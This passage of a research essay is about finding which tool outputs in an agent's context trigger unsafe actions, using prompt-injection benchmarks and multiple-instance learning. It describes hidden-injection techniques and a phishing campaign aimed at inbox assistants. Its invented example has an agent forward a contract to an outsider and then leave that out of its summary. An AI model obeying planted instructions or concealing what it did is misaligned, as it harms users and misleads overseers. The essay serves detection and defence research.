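# Locating the parts of a long context that trigger unsafe model behavior

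## What counts as the trigger in a long context?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open emails, query databases, run code or send messages. Whatever a tool returns is added to the text the model uses to choose its next step. Much of that text comes from people the user has never met. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to redirect the agent. When an agent does something unsafe after reading dozens of documents, investigators want to know which ones led to the action.

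Researchers can look for the trigger by scanning the text for planted instructions, deleting parts of the input and measuring how the output changes, or inspecting the model's internal activations as it processes the input. They might also be able to train a scoring model to identify the responsible part of each unsafe run using only whole runs labelled "safe" or "unsafe", an approach called multiple-instance learning. Nobody appears to have published a test of this approach on the tool output behind an agent's unsafe action, though *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) addresses the related problem of finding the decisive error in a failed task without step-level labels. Researchers need to define "the responsible part" before asking whether the approach could work.

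Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox. The agent retrieves six emails, one per tool call. The fourth looks like a supplier's newsletter, but it contains an instruction for any assistant that reads it to forward the file contract.pdf to an outside address. The agent forwards the file, then writes a summary that doesn't mention forwarding it.

The case is invented, but real cases are similar. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the security firm Barracuda, in which a single email carried an ordinary lure for the human recipient and a hidden instruction for the assistant that summarises the inbox. Attackers often hide such instructions in HTML comments, text made invisible by styling, encoded data or zero-width characters, so a person reading the email may see nothing odd. Barracuda did not say how widespread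 the campaign was.

### What the model has to work with

A run's trajectory is its full record, including instructions, messages, tool outputs, reasoning and actions. The context is the text the model has as input when it chooses a step. To score parts of a context, one first divides it into segments. In the inbox example, the natural segments are the six emails, but sentences would also work. The choice matters because the planted line may be only 40 tokens of a 200-token email.

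Tokens are the words and word-pieces in which a language model reads text. For every token, each layer of the network computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the token together with whatever the network has drawn in from the text before it. Attention is the mechanism that does the drawing in. For one attention head in one layer, the weight that token $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$ is

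$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the network computes from the two tokens, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A model has many layers with many heads each, so there is no single number for how much the forwarding command "attended to" the fourth email. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, who build a locator out of attention weights, warn that the raw weights are noisy and vary a good deal between heads and layers.

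A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's hidden states without changing the model itself. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes $z = w \cdot h + b$ from a hidden state $h$, and a squashing function turns $z$ into a probability. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a probe to the hidden state just before the agent starts its reply. In the inbox example, such a probe could raise an alarm right after the fourth email arrives, but it would not show which line of the email was the trigger.

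### Suspicious, registered, causal

People who set out to locate "the trigger" have aimed at different targets, and they do not always say which.

Some methods look for suspicious text, meaning text that an attacker put there or that reads as if one had. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as the injected prompt itself, regardless of what the model went on to do, and its method needs no access to the model under attack. Text is not suspicious just because it looks like an instruction. An inbox is full of sentences like "please send this on to finance", and most of them come from colleagues. *AlignSentinel* (2026) separates instructions that conflict with the user's from instructions that agree with them and from text with no instruction.

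Others look for text the model has registered. The word should carry no more weight than this: the text leaves a trace in the hidden states that a probe can read. Dong and colleagues mark a turn as exposed when the latest tool result contains an injected attack, whatever the agent does next, and train probes to predict that label. On environments, attacks and system prompts that the probes had not met in training, the best layer of each of eight models separated exposed from unexposed turns almost perfectly. (They picked the best layer on the same test data, which flatters the figures a little.)

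The remaining target is text that caused the action, and this is the one that deserves the name "trigger": the segment or segments without which the model would not have taken the unsafe step. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, turn the idea into a quantity. For a context $C$, an action $Y$ and a segment $X$, they compute

$$\Delta_X(Y; C) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X),$$

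the drop in the log-probability of the action when $X$ is gone. Say the model gives forwarding the file a probability of 0.60 with all six emails in place and 0.003 once someone deletes the fourth. Then $\Delta$ for the fourth email is $\ln(0.60/0.003) \approx 5.3$. If deleting the second email only moves the probability from 0.60 to 0.58, its $\Delta$ is about 0.03.

In the everyday sense, the user's request also caused the forwarding, since without it the agent would never have opened the inbox. But deleting the request from a finished context leaves the fourth email in place, and Kim and colleagues find that in successful attacks the user's request often has a $\Delta$ near zero for the malicious action. Their method raises an alarm when some piece of untrusted text supports the action more than the user's request does. Gao and colleagues observe high attention on the user's query and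 the description of the tool the agent calls, as well as on the injected instruction. They then ask whether the source of the guiding text had the authority to direct that action. Both approaches look for the trigger among the parts of the context that should not have been steering the agent. There may be more than one such part if the attacker spreads an instruction over several emails.

If the agent instead reads the fourth email, ignores the planted line and writes its summary, the suspicious text is still there. A probe for exposure should still fire, since the model has read the same words. But a trigger locator should return nothing, because there was no unsafe action. Harmless text can also trigger an unsafe action. If the agent ignores the fourth email but forwards the file anyway because it misread a harmless remark in the second, a search for suspicious text would lead an investigator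 to the wrong email.

### Most injections that an agent reads do nothing

The difference between exposure (the instruction is in the context) and compliance (the agent acts on it) matters because agents often don't comply. Many of the measurements come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has four simulated workplaces (office software, a messaging service, travel booking and a bank), with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. The data that the tools return has marked slots for injected instructions, and after each run a program checks the state of the environment to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

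Dong and colleagues ran eight models on AgentDojo and separately counted the runs in which the agent called a tool that read the poisoned field, since the model can't see the injection until then. In such runs, the attack succeeded 24.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B, a small model, and 0.4% of the time against the far larger GLM-5.2. A perfect detector of injected text would therefore identify the cause of an unsafe action in only about one in 250 of these GLM-5.2 runs. The environment mattered as much as the model, with Qwen3-8B complying in 63.4% of such runs in the messaging environment and 1.0% in the office one.

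Human attackers do not do much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. In one scenario, which closely resembles the inbox example, the attacker uses a spoofed marketing email to tell the agent to mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the summary. The success rates somewhat understate how often agents obeyed, because in most scenarios an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply did not reveal it.

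An agent can register an injection and still fail to defend itself against it. Dong and colleagues had another language model read the agent's written reasoning at 634 turns where their probe had correctly detected an injection. All the turns came from Qwen3-8B in two of the hardest settings. In 30.9% of them, the reasoning never mentioned the risk. In 47.0%, the agent recognised the risk in its reasoning but failed to defend itself at that turn. In the remaining 22.1%, the agent judged the content unsafe and acted accordingly.

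How accurately a probe can predict a label depends on which label is chosen. Dong and colleagues trained probes on the same model to predict three labels, and scored them by AUROC, which measures how well a score separates positives from negatives (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 for an injection in the latest tool result, 0.87 to 0.93 for an injection anywhere earlier in the context, and 0.83 to 0.89 for the eventual success of the attack. Some of that gap is to be expected, since the outcome also depends on later turns. But eventual success, the hardest of the three to predict from a single hidden state, is the label an investigator usually has.

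### Detection, localization and how to score them

Detection is determining whether a context contains a trigger, while localization is finding where the trigger is. A system can be good at one and poor at the other, and the two need different metrics.

The usual summary of detection performance is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, including ones nobody would use, so practitioners also report the true-positive rate (the share of real cases caught) at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged). If ten of 10,000 inbox runs contain a successful attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate finds nine of them and raises about 100 false alarms. With a 5% false-positive rate, it would raise about 500 false alarms to find the same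 nine attacks.

What counts as a positive case depends on the target. If the agent reads the fourth email and ignores it, Dong and colleagues label that turn positive, but Gao and colleagues label it negative because they count only actions guided by an unauthorised instruction. An AUROC of 0.95 on one labelling is therefore weak evidence of performance on the other.

The simplest score for localization is the top-1 hit rate, the share of cases in which the highest-scoring segment is the right one. This rate is worth comparing with chance, which depends on the number of segments. A random guess is right 17% of the time among six emails but less than 2% of the time among sixty tool outputs.

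When the answer is a stretch of text, the standard score is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true spans divided by the total text they cover. Suppose the planted line occupies tokens 121 to 160 of the fourth email and a locator returns tokens 131 to 180. The spans share 30 tokens and cover 60 in total, so the IoU is 0.5. Gao and colleagues report the share of cases that reach an IoU of 0.5 and the share that reach 0.7; this prediction would meet only the first threshold. A locator that returned the whole 200-token email would score a top-1 hit at the email level but an IoU of only 0.2.

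Localization scores also tend to leave out detection errors. Gao and colleagues compute IoU only over successful attacks, and Jia and colleagues start from data already known to be contaminated. In practice, detection errors add to the localization errors.

All these location scores require a true location to compare against. Benchmarks like AgentDojo are especially attractive because their planted injections provide one, although the planted spot is the true trigger only in runs where the agent complied. Without a planted injection, the true location is hard to identify. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science graduate students read long records of failed agent runs and marked the step at the root of each failure. When two students marked the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Those were task failures with no attacker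 involved, but unsafe actions that nobody staged may well be as hard to trace.

### What a location is good for

In one forensic use, Jia and colleagues set up product pages with seven genuine reviews and three that together held an injected prompt, then tried to identify which reviews, and therefore which user accounts, were responsible. Identifying whole reviews is precise enough for this purpose. Finding suspicious text is also the right aim, because the operator of a review site wants to know about a malicious account even when its attack fails. One of the two attack methods they tried failed for 70% of the products.

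Another use is to remove the located text and let the agent carry on. In AgentDojo's travel environment, Jia and colleagues measured a task score of 0.65 without attacks, 0.37 under attack and 0.63 after their tool removed the text it had located. In the messaging environment, where the tool missed more of the injected text, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.62 under attack and recovered only to 0.71. Deleting the text may not be enough if the agent has already reasoned about it. After reading the fourth email, the agent may have written "next, forward contract.pdf" in its own notes, and that note remains after the email is removed. Kim and colleagues therefore clean only the segment that dominates the decision, blank out the reasoning that came after it, and have the agent choose again.

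The third use is to shorten what a person must read. Here the cause matters, because a reviewer wants to know why the agent sent the file out. Users mostly see the agent's final reply, and Dziemian and colleagues argue that the tool logs behind it are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Studies of task failures show how much reading can be involved. The failed search-agent runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens, and its annotators worked from a language model's list of candidate passages because reading each run in full was too slow. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours finding the decisive errors in a set of agent logs. AgentDojo runs are much shorter. In the corpus of Dong and colleagues, the typical run has three or four agent turns, and Qwen3-8B, which produced the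 longest contexts of the six models they measured, averaged 5,648 tokens. Good results on AgentDojo therefore don't show that a locator works on the longer runs where reviewers most need one.

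## How does multiple-instance learning score the parts from a label on the whole?

Multiple-instance learning (MIL) needs labels only for whole runs, which are easier to get than labels for their parts. A program can check after a run whether contract.pdf went to an outside address, but someone usually has to read the run to tell which email led the agent to send it. *TRACE* (2026) draws on three agent-safety benchmarks whose task is to classify a whole trajectory as safe or unsafe. Labels for single steps are scarcer. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained and tested a detector on a benchmark with 71,024 labelled steps, but the benchmark was synthetic and they created it themselves.

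### The standard assumption

The name "multiple-instance learning" comes from work on drug design. In *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997) wanted to predict whether a molecule smells of musk. A molecule takes on many shapes as its bonds rotate, and typically only one or a few fit the binding site that produces the effect. Human testers could judge the molecule but not its separate shapes. Dietterich and colleagues compare this to a locksmith who has to work out what opens a supply room from the staff's key chains. Each chain has one key that fits, but the locksmith may not try the keys in the door.

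Their best algorithm described each shape by a list of measurements and grew a box in the space of those measurements, looking for the smallest one that contained at least one shape of every active molecule and no shape of any inactive one. It predicted 89% of molecules correctly, on data sets of 92 and 102 molecules, while algorithms that ignored the problem did very poorly. (The 89% is for molecules. It does not measure how often the algorithm had the right shape.)

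In today's terms the molecule is a bag and its shapes are instances. Let a bag hold instances $x_1, \dots, x_K$ with labels $y_k \in \{0, 1\}$ that nobody has recorded. The standard assumption is that the bag is positive if and only if at least one instance is positive, which Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, write as

$$Y = \max_k y_k.$$

A negative label is much more informative than a positive one, because it means every instance in the bag is negative. A positive label on a bag of six emails means only that at least one is positive, which leaves 63 possible combinations of labels for the emails.

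Training can narrow down the candidate triggers because the same scoring model has to fit the labels of every run. Suppose early in training the model gives its highest score in the unsafe inbox run to the second email, a payment reminder. Training raises that score further. But payment reminders also appear in safe runs, where training lowers their scores, and over thousands of runs the changes roughly cancel. Text that appears mostly in unsafe runs keeps its higher score. Whether that text is the trigger depends on what else differs between the safe and unsafe runs.

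### Turning a trajectory into a bag

Pinjari and Saint-Germain write a trajectory as a sequence of steps

$$s_t = (\text{tool}_t, \text{thought}_t, \text{args}_t, \text{obs}_t),$$

where the four entries are the tool the agent called, its stated reasoning, the arguments it passed and the observation that came back. One could simply make each step an instance. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, uses a labelling rule that fits the standard assumption exactly: a detector checks for forbidden events after every action, and a single hazard makes the entire trajectory unsafe.

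Under that rule, however, the positive instances are the harmful actions. A scorer trained on whole steps could get every label right by giving a high score to the call that forwards contract.pdf, which the investigator already knows about. To search for the trigger, the investigator has to leave out the agent's own actions and reasoning and fill the bag with what the agent read before it acted, which in the inbox run is the six emails.

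Under the standard assumption, the agent acts unsafely if and only if it has read at least one email that is a trigger by itself. An instruction spread over two emails violates this assumption, and MIL has looser assumptions for such cases. A more common problem is that the agent often reads a planted instruction without following it, so the same line can make one run positive but not the next. The guard model in *StepGuard* (2026) has separate outputs for whether a risk source is present and whether the run is unsafe.

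At the 0.4% success rate that Dong and colleagues measured for attacks on GLM-5.2, a thousand runs exposed to an injection would give about four positive bags and 996 negative ones. If the scorer looked only at the text of each email, training would mostly teach it that planted instructions are harmless. A scorer that works on hidden states has a better chance, because those states might differ when the agent is about to comply. Labelling every exposed run positive would also remove the conflict, but the scorer would then learn to locate all injections, including the many that had no effect.

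We also have to choose what units to divide the bag into. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) lists words, sentences, passages and paragraphs among the units that text researchers have used. Suppose each of the six emails is 200 tokens long and the planted line takes up 40 tokens of the fourth.

- With whole emails as instances, the bag has six instances and one of them is positive. The scorer needs a single vector for each email, though. If that vector is the average of the email's hidden states, the planted line contributes only a fifth of it.
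- Sentences give a more precise location. But an instruction may run over two or three of them, and the sentence with the command in it may look harmless without the one before.
- With tokens there are 1,200 instances, each with a hidden state ready to use. It is less clear what a positive token is. The word "the" in the planted line is part of the trigger, yet it would be odd to call it one.

No segment size is obviously best. *LongPIBench* (2026) ran existing injection detectors on long contexts cut into segments, and none balanced false alarms and misses well across the segment sizes. The test did not focus on MIL, so it shows only that cutting up a context does not by itself solve the problem.

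Ilse and colleagues also assume that the instances in a bag have no order and do not depend on one another. *SafeMIL* (2025), which learns safe behaviour from recorded trajectories, states the same condition. Agent runs violate it because later tool calls depend on earlier results. Each hidden state also includes information from earlier text, so the hidden states of tokens in the fifth and sixth emails can contain information from the fourth.

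### Pooling the scores

A scorer might give the six emails scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.04. A pooling function combines these scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into one score $p$ for the run. Training adjusts the scorer to reduce a loss that compares $p$ with the label, usually $-\log p$ for an unsafe run and $-\log(1-p)$ for a safe one. By the chain rule, email $i$'s contribution to the update is proportional to $\partial p / \partial s_i$, so an email for which this derivative is zero has no effect on the update.

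| Pooling | Score for the run | Inbox example | Emails that receive gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | $\max_i s_i$ | 0.90 | Only the fourth |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ | 0.19 | All six, equally |
| Noisy-OR | $1 - \prod_i (1 - s_i)$ | 0.92 | All six, the fourth nine to ten times as strongly as the others |
| Top-$k$, with $k = 2$ | Mean of the $k$ highest scores | 0.50 | The fourth and fifth, equally |
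| Attention | $\sum_i a_i s_i$, with learned weights $a_i$ that sum to one | 0.65 if the fourth has weight 0.70, the fifth 0.10 and the rest 0.05 each | All six, in proportion to their weights |

Max pooling follows the standard assumption exactly, but its weakness is that each run corrects the scorer through a single instance. In *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) study the detection of sounds in recordings, where each recording is a bag and its instances are short frames. They note that if a sound occurs several times, max pooling may easily miss the occurrences outside the top-scoring frame. Similarly, if two emails carried the planted command, the scorer could fit the label by finding only one. Wang and colleagues used networks that also pass the correction on to neighbouring frames. A simple probe on frozen hidden states can't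 do this, so with tokens as instances, each run would correct its scoring of only one token.

Mean pooling spreads the correction over all the emails, including the harmless ones. For the unsafe run to reach a score of 0.9, the six email scores would have to add up to 5.4, so none could be below 0.4. Ilse and colleagues call the mean a bad choice for pooling instance scores but say it can work for pooling vectors.

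Noisy-OR treats the scores as independent probabilities and computes the chance that at least one email is a trigger. For a safe run, the loss splits into a sum, $-\log(1-p) = -\sum_i \log(1 - s_i)$, so training treats each email as a labelled negative example, as the standard assumption requires. But noisy-OR works poorly in large bags, where many small scores can combine into a high pooled score. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) gives the example of an utterance with 130 frames in which one speech sound scores about 0.02 throughout. The pooled score is $1 - 0.98^{130} \approx 0.93$. The predicted label is right and the loss is small, so training does little to raise any frame's score, even though the system hasn't located the sound.

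The independence assumption also makes noisy-OR penalize false alarms too heavily. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so one mistake tends to cover several of them, and noisy-OR multiplies the penalty. In the same comparison, the penalty for a false alarm over seven frames was about 15.5 under max pooling and would have been at least 48 under noisy-OR. The noisy-OR system's scores were too low to be useful, and its error rate on a speech recognition test was 91.5%, against 40.7% for max pooling. Tokens in a planted sentence are neighbours in the same way, and a context can contain thousands of tokens.

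Top-$k$ pooling averages the $k$ highest scores in a bag, a compromise between the max and the mean. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, use it to detect false answers from language models, treating each answer as a bag and its tokens as the instances. They set $k = \lfloor 0.1\,l \rfloor + 1$ for an answer of $l$ tokens and train the detector to raise this average for false answers and lower it for correct ones. Only the selected tokens enter the loss, apart from a smoothness penalty, $(s_i - s_{i-1})^2$, which keeps the scores of adjacent tokens close. Choosing $k$ means guessing how much of a bag is positive. The formula gives $k = 121$ for the 1,200 tokens of the inbox run, so at least 81 of the selected tokens would lie outside the 40-token planted line. In an unsafe run, training would raise the scores of those tokens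 too.

With attention pooling, the model learns the weights along with the scores, so it can fit the label of a safe run without correcting a wrong score. Suppose the scorer wrongly gives one harmless email 0.90 and the other five 0.05 each. Training can lower the run's score by lowering the 0.90 or by reducing that email's weight. If the weight falls to 0.01, the run scores about 0.06, which fits the "safe" label well, but the email keeps its 0.90 and would mislead anyone who used the email scores to find a trigger. Wang and colleagues derive this from the gradient of the weights, $(s_i - p)/\sum_j w_j$ (where $w_j$ are the weights before normalisation), which in a negative bag shifts weight towards low-scoring frames. They also found it in their recordings, where a system correctly reported that there was no bus while many frames scored high for one.

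They recommend linear softmax instead, which uses the scores themselves as weights: $p = \sum_i s_i^2 / \sum_i s_i$. In the inbox example it gives 0.72. For an unsafe run, its gradient raises every score above $p/2$, here 0.36, and lowers every score below that. The fourth email's score would rise and the other five would fall, which is the desired update if the fourth email triggered the unsafe behavior. If a different email did, the update strengthens the mistake until other runs correct it.

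### Score first or pool first

All the calculations above score each part and then pool the scores. The alternative is to pool the parts' features into one vector and score that. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, who apply MIL to the hidden states of language models, call the two designs instance-based and embedding-based. For hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_K$ they amount to

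$$S_{\text{instance}} = \mathrm{pool}\big(f(h_1), \dots, f(h_K)\big), \qquad S_{\text{embedding}} = g\big(\mathrm{pool}(h_1, \dots, h_K)\big).$$

The instance-based design computes a separate score for the fourth email, $f(h_4)$, though that score may be inaccurate. The embedding-based design computes no score for individual emails, because its scorer $g$ takes a single vector that already mixes them together.

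Feature-wise max pooling can thoroughly mix evidence from different parts of a context. Fujikawa and Sato transform each token's hidden state into a list of features, take the highest value of each feature over all tokens, and score the resulting list. If one feature responds to commands and another to outside addresses, the highest value of the first might come from a colleague's email ("please send this on to finance") and that of the second from an invoice. The pooled list then has high values for both features, though no email contained both a command and an outside address. This can help detection, since evidence may well be scattered over a text, and Fujikawa and Sato chose the design partly for that reason. But it hinders localization because there is no single email to identify as the trigger.

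Attention pooling seems to offer a way out. Ilse and colleagues compute the pooled vector as a weighted average,

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\}},$$

where training sets the matrix $V$ and the vector $w$ together with the scorer $g$. (A gated version multiplies the tanh term by a second learned term, so that it can express more complicated relations.) Every instance now has a number attached to it, and in the examples Ilse and colleagues show, the large weights fall on the right ones. One test used bags of handwritten digits that were positive if they contained a nine. In a bag of 13 digits, the network gave high weights to all the nines.

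The weight $a_k$ is the share of instance $k$ in the pooled vector, and it doesn't show whether the instance raised or lowered the score. If $g$ is linear, so that the score before squashing is $c^\top z + b$, instance $k$ contributes $a_k\,(c^\top h_k)$. Suppose the second email has a weight of 0.50 and $c^\top h_2 = -1$, while the fourth has a weight of 0.30 and $c^\top h_4 = 6$. The second contributes $-0.5$ and the fourth $+1.8$. Ranking the emails by weight would put the second first, although it made the "unsafe" verdict less likely. Ranking them by contribution avoids this error when $g$ is linear. If the scorer has further layers, there is generally no unique way to divide the score among the instances.

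The weights also sum to one in every bag. In a run with six harmless emails, at least one email still gets a weight of one sixth or more, so a large weight alone does not show that a trigger is present. Ilse and colleagues describe the attention weights as a proxy for instance scores. How good a proxy they are in language models has to be tested.

Embedding-based designs remain popular because they often classify bags better. Ilse and colleagues cut 58 breast-tissue images into 672 patches each and discarded the mostly white ones. For classifying whole images, they measured an AUROC of 0.61 when they scored each patch and took the max, 0.72 when they took the mean instead, and 0.78 with attention pooling. Averaging the patch vectors and then scoring the average gave 0.80, about the same as attention. A researcher who chose a design by its accuracy on whole images might pick one that gives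 no patch scores.

### One segment in hundreds

A positive instance is also called a witness, and the share of witnesses in a positive bag is the witness rate. In the benchmark of Pinjari and Saint-Germain, an attacked trajectory has 3 to 11 steps and the injection enters at one of them, so the rate is between 9% and 33%. The rate is much lower in other settings. *MINE* (2026) introduces a test set in which the injected text sits in contexts that average 4,032 words. A 30-word instruction would make up about 0.7% of a context that long.

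Carbonneau and colleagues compared 16 methods at different witness rates, which they controlled by sorting letters of the alphabet and simulated particle collisions into artificial bags. All the methods were less accurate at lower rates. When more than half of the instances in a positive bag were positive, an ordinary classifier that gave each instance its bag's label classified instances as well as the best MIL methods. At the lowest rate, with one witness per bag, a method that trains only on the top-scoring instance of each positive bag did comparatively well.

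Suppose an agent reads 300 tool outputs and one of them is the trigger. Even if the scorer has learned to give the trigger 0.90 and every other output 0.05, mean pooling gives this run 0.053 and a safe run 0.050. Averaging feature vectors instead of scores dilutes the trigger in the same proportion, unless its features are unusually strong. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) describes this risk for tissue images, where the diagnosis may depend on a single atypical cell and any compression that ignores the task may discard that cell.

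Max pooling avoids the dilution but is vulnerable to false alarms in long runs. If the scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 6% for a safe run with six outputs and 95% for one with 300. Early training is also difficult, because an untrained scorer's top choice among 300 outputs is the trigger in only about one in 300 unsafe runs. Nearly all the early corrections therefore raise the score of a harmless output, and training has to rely on the safe runs to undo them.

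One advantage of long bags is that a safe run with 300 outputs supplies 300 certain negatives. Ilse and colleagues even argue that MIL gets easier as bags grow. In their digit experiments, however, a larger positive bag probably also held more nines, whereas a longer agent run may still contain only one planted email. According to Carbonneau and colleagues, a theoretical analysis by Sabato and Tishby found that the statistical performance of MIL depends only mildly on the number of instances per bag. The witness rate therefore probably matters more than the length.

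Some methods build in an estimate of the witness rate. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, train a probe on the hidden states of every token in a statement to classify it as true, false or neither. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only the last word settles whether the statement is true, so most tokens carry no useful signal. First, a classifier learns from the bags and picks out the most informative tokens. The method then relabels tokens in positive bags as positive if they score above the $1-\eta$ quantile, where $\eta$ is a prior guess at the share of positive tokens, and relabels the rest as negative. Finally, it trains an ordinary classifier on the relabelled tokens, ignoring the bags.

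Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also knew from the form of their statements where the answer would be, so they accepted positive tokens only from that part. Nothing comparable marks the planted line in an email. $\eta$ is also harder to guess for agents, because one bad output may be one of six in a short run and one of 300 in a long one. Carbonneau and colleagues list the assumption of a constant witness rate as a drawback of methods that use it as a parameter.

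The best pooling function also depends on the witness rate. In *Joint Analysis of Acoustic Scenes and Sound Events with Weakly labeled Data* (2022), max pooling worked well for brief sounds such as cutlery and typing, and average pooling worked well for long ones such as a large vehicle. Attention pooling did reasonably well on both and performed best overall. A single planted line in a long run is more like a brief sound. If an attacker repeated the instruction in every tool output, averaging would lose much less of the signal.

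## Do labels on the whole lead a model to the right part?

A scorer can classify every run correctly and still pick the wrong email every time. Suppose researchers collected all their unsafe inbox runs in a week when the company sent out a payroll notice with a new legal footer, and all their safe runs in other weeks. Every unsafe run then contains the footer, and no safe run does. The notice is the second email, and the planted line is in the fourth, as before.

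Two scorers now fit the data. One gives 1 to the planted line, the other gives 1 to the footer, and each gives 0 to everything else. With max pooling, both score every unsafe run 1 and every safe run 0, so both have zero loss and an AUROC of 1. Fresh runs from the same collection would not separate them. But the top-1 hit rate is 100% for the first scorer and 0% for the second. A better pooling function won't help either, because the labels fit both scorers equally well.

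### What the safe runs have to contain

A single safe run containing the footer would in principle rule it out as a trigger, because under the standard assumption a negative label means that every part of the bag is negative. An unsafe run without the footer is less useful because it shows only that something else can trigger the action. A scorer that gives 1 to both the footer and the planted line would still fit every label. So the harmless material in unsafe runs must also appear in safe runs for the labels to rule it out.

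Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, turn this requirement into a formal condition. For any set $S$ of negative instances, let $\mathcal{C}^+(S)$ be the positive bags that contain something from $S$, and $\mathcal{C}^-(S)$ the negative bags that do. The condition is that some constant $M$ satisfies

$$\frac{\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{C}^+(S))}{\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{C}^-(S))} \le M$$

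for every such set that occurs at all. They prove that, with a pooling function of their own and a suitable setting of it, the true instance labels are then the only scores that minimise the expected loss. In the payroll example the ratio is infinite for the footer, so the guarantee lapses.

They call the condition mild, and it is easy to meet because $M$ can be any finite number, but a large $M$ is nearly as bad in practice as an infinite one. If all 1,000 unsafe runs contain the footer and ten of 1,000 safe runs do, the ratio is 100 and the condition holds. The footer scorer still classifies 99.5% of the runs correctly, and training may well stop there. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* warns that models which learn from labelled bags are prone to such shortcuts, particularly when training data is scarce.

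Real agent data could easily contain spurious cues less obvious than a footer. In the AgentDojo runs of Dong and colleagues, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded far more often in the messaging environment than in the office one. If those runs were pooled and labelled by outcome, most of the unsafe ones would contain chat messages. Text typical of chat would then predict the unsafe label without triggering the unsafe behavior.

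One remedy is to rerun each unsafe task with only the planted line removed. If the agent behaves safely, the new run contains the footer, the chat messages and the five other emails, and its label clears them all. Benchmarks that insert their injections automatically make these twins cheap. (Deleting the line also identifies the trigger in that particular run, so training on twins only pays off on later runs, where nobody knows what to delete.)

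A shortcut does less harm when it is in the same segment as the trigger. If every attack in the training data opens with the same phrase, a scorer that recognises only that phrase will still choose the fourth email, but it will fail once an attacker words the instruction differently.

### Learning from what is missing

Safe runs can also share a feature that unsafe runs lack. If a mail gateway stamped "scanned" on one email in every safe run and on none in the unsafe runs, a model could predict "unsafe" whenever the stamp is missing. Taking the maximum of separate email scores rules this out, because adding an email can't lower the maximum. Designs that pool the emails' features before scoring can still learn this shortcut.

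*Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) tests for this failure with artificial bags. Each instance is a list of 16 random numbers. Positive bags contain one to four instances from a recognisable positive group, along with background instances. In training, every negative bag also contains one bait instance that is extremely easy to recognise. At test time, the bait appears in the positive bags instead. A model that looks for positive instances should be unaffected, while a model that relies on the absence of the bait will get the labels backwards.

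Each network was trained on 100,000 bags and tested on 10,000. The attention-pooling network of Ilse and colleagues had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.0 in the test. Three other popular networks had the same scores: one that pools features without attention, one built on graphs and one built on transformers. A fifth never learned the task. mi-Net, an older design that scores each instance and takes the maximum, reached 1.0 in the test, as did CausalMIL, a recent method that infers a label for every instance.

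Passing the test proves little, as Raff and Holt stress. A method that ignores the structure of bags and gives every instance its bag's label also passed, with a test AUROC of 0.998. The bait was in the negative bags. If it had been in every positive training bag and no negative one, it would have been a footer, and mi-Net could have learned to rely on it too. Restricting mi-Net to a maximum also limits what it can detect. In a second test, where a bag is positive only if two different kinds of instance occur together, the attention-pooling network scored 1.0 and mi-Net scored 0.0.

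### Which designs can learn the parts

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, use learning theory to ask when an algorithm that can learn to classify bags can also learn to classify instances. In their framework, an algorithm can learn a task if, with enough data, it very probably comes close to the lowest error its family of models can reach, whatever distribution the data follow.

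Jang and Kwon's central condition is that the prediction for an instance must depend only on that instance. Attention pooling violates this condition because its weights sum to one over the bag, so editing the second email changes the weighted features of the fourth. Conjunctive pooling scores each email from its own features, then applies the weights to the scores. Of the five types of pooling they analyse, it is the only one they prove able to learn instances when the instances in a bag depend on one another. For plain pooling of instance scores, they prove this only when the instances are independent.

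They tested the prediction on bags of handwritten digits, where the label of every instance is known.

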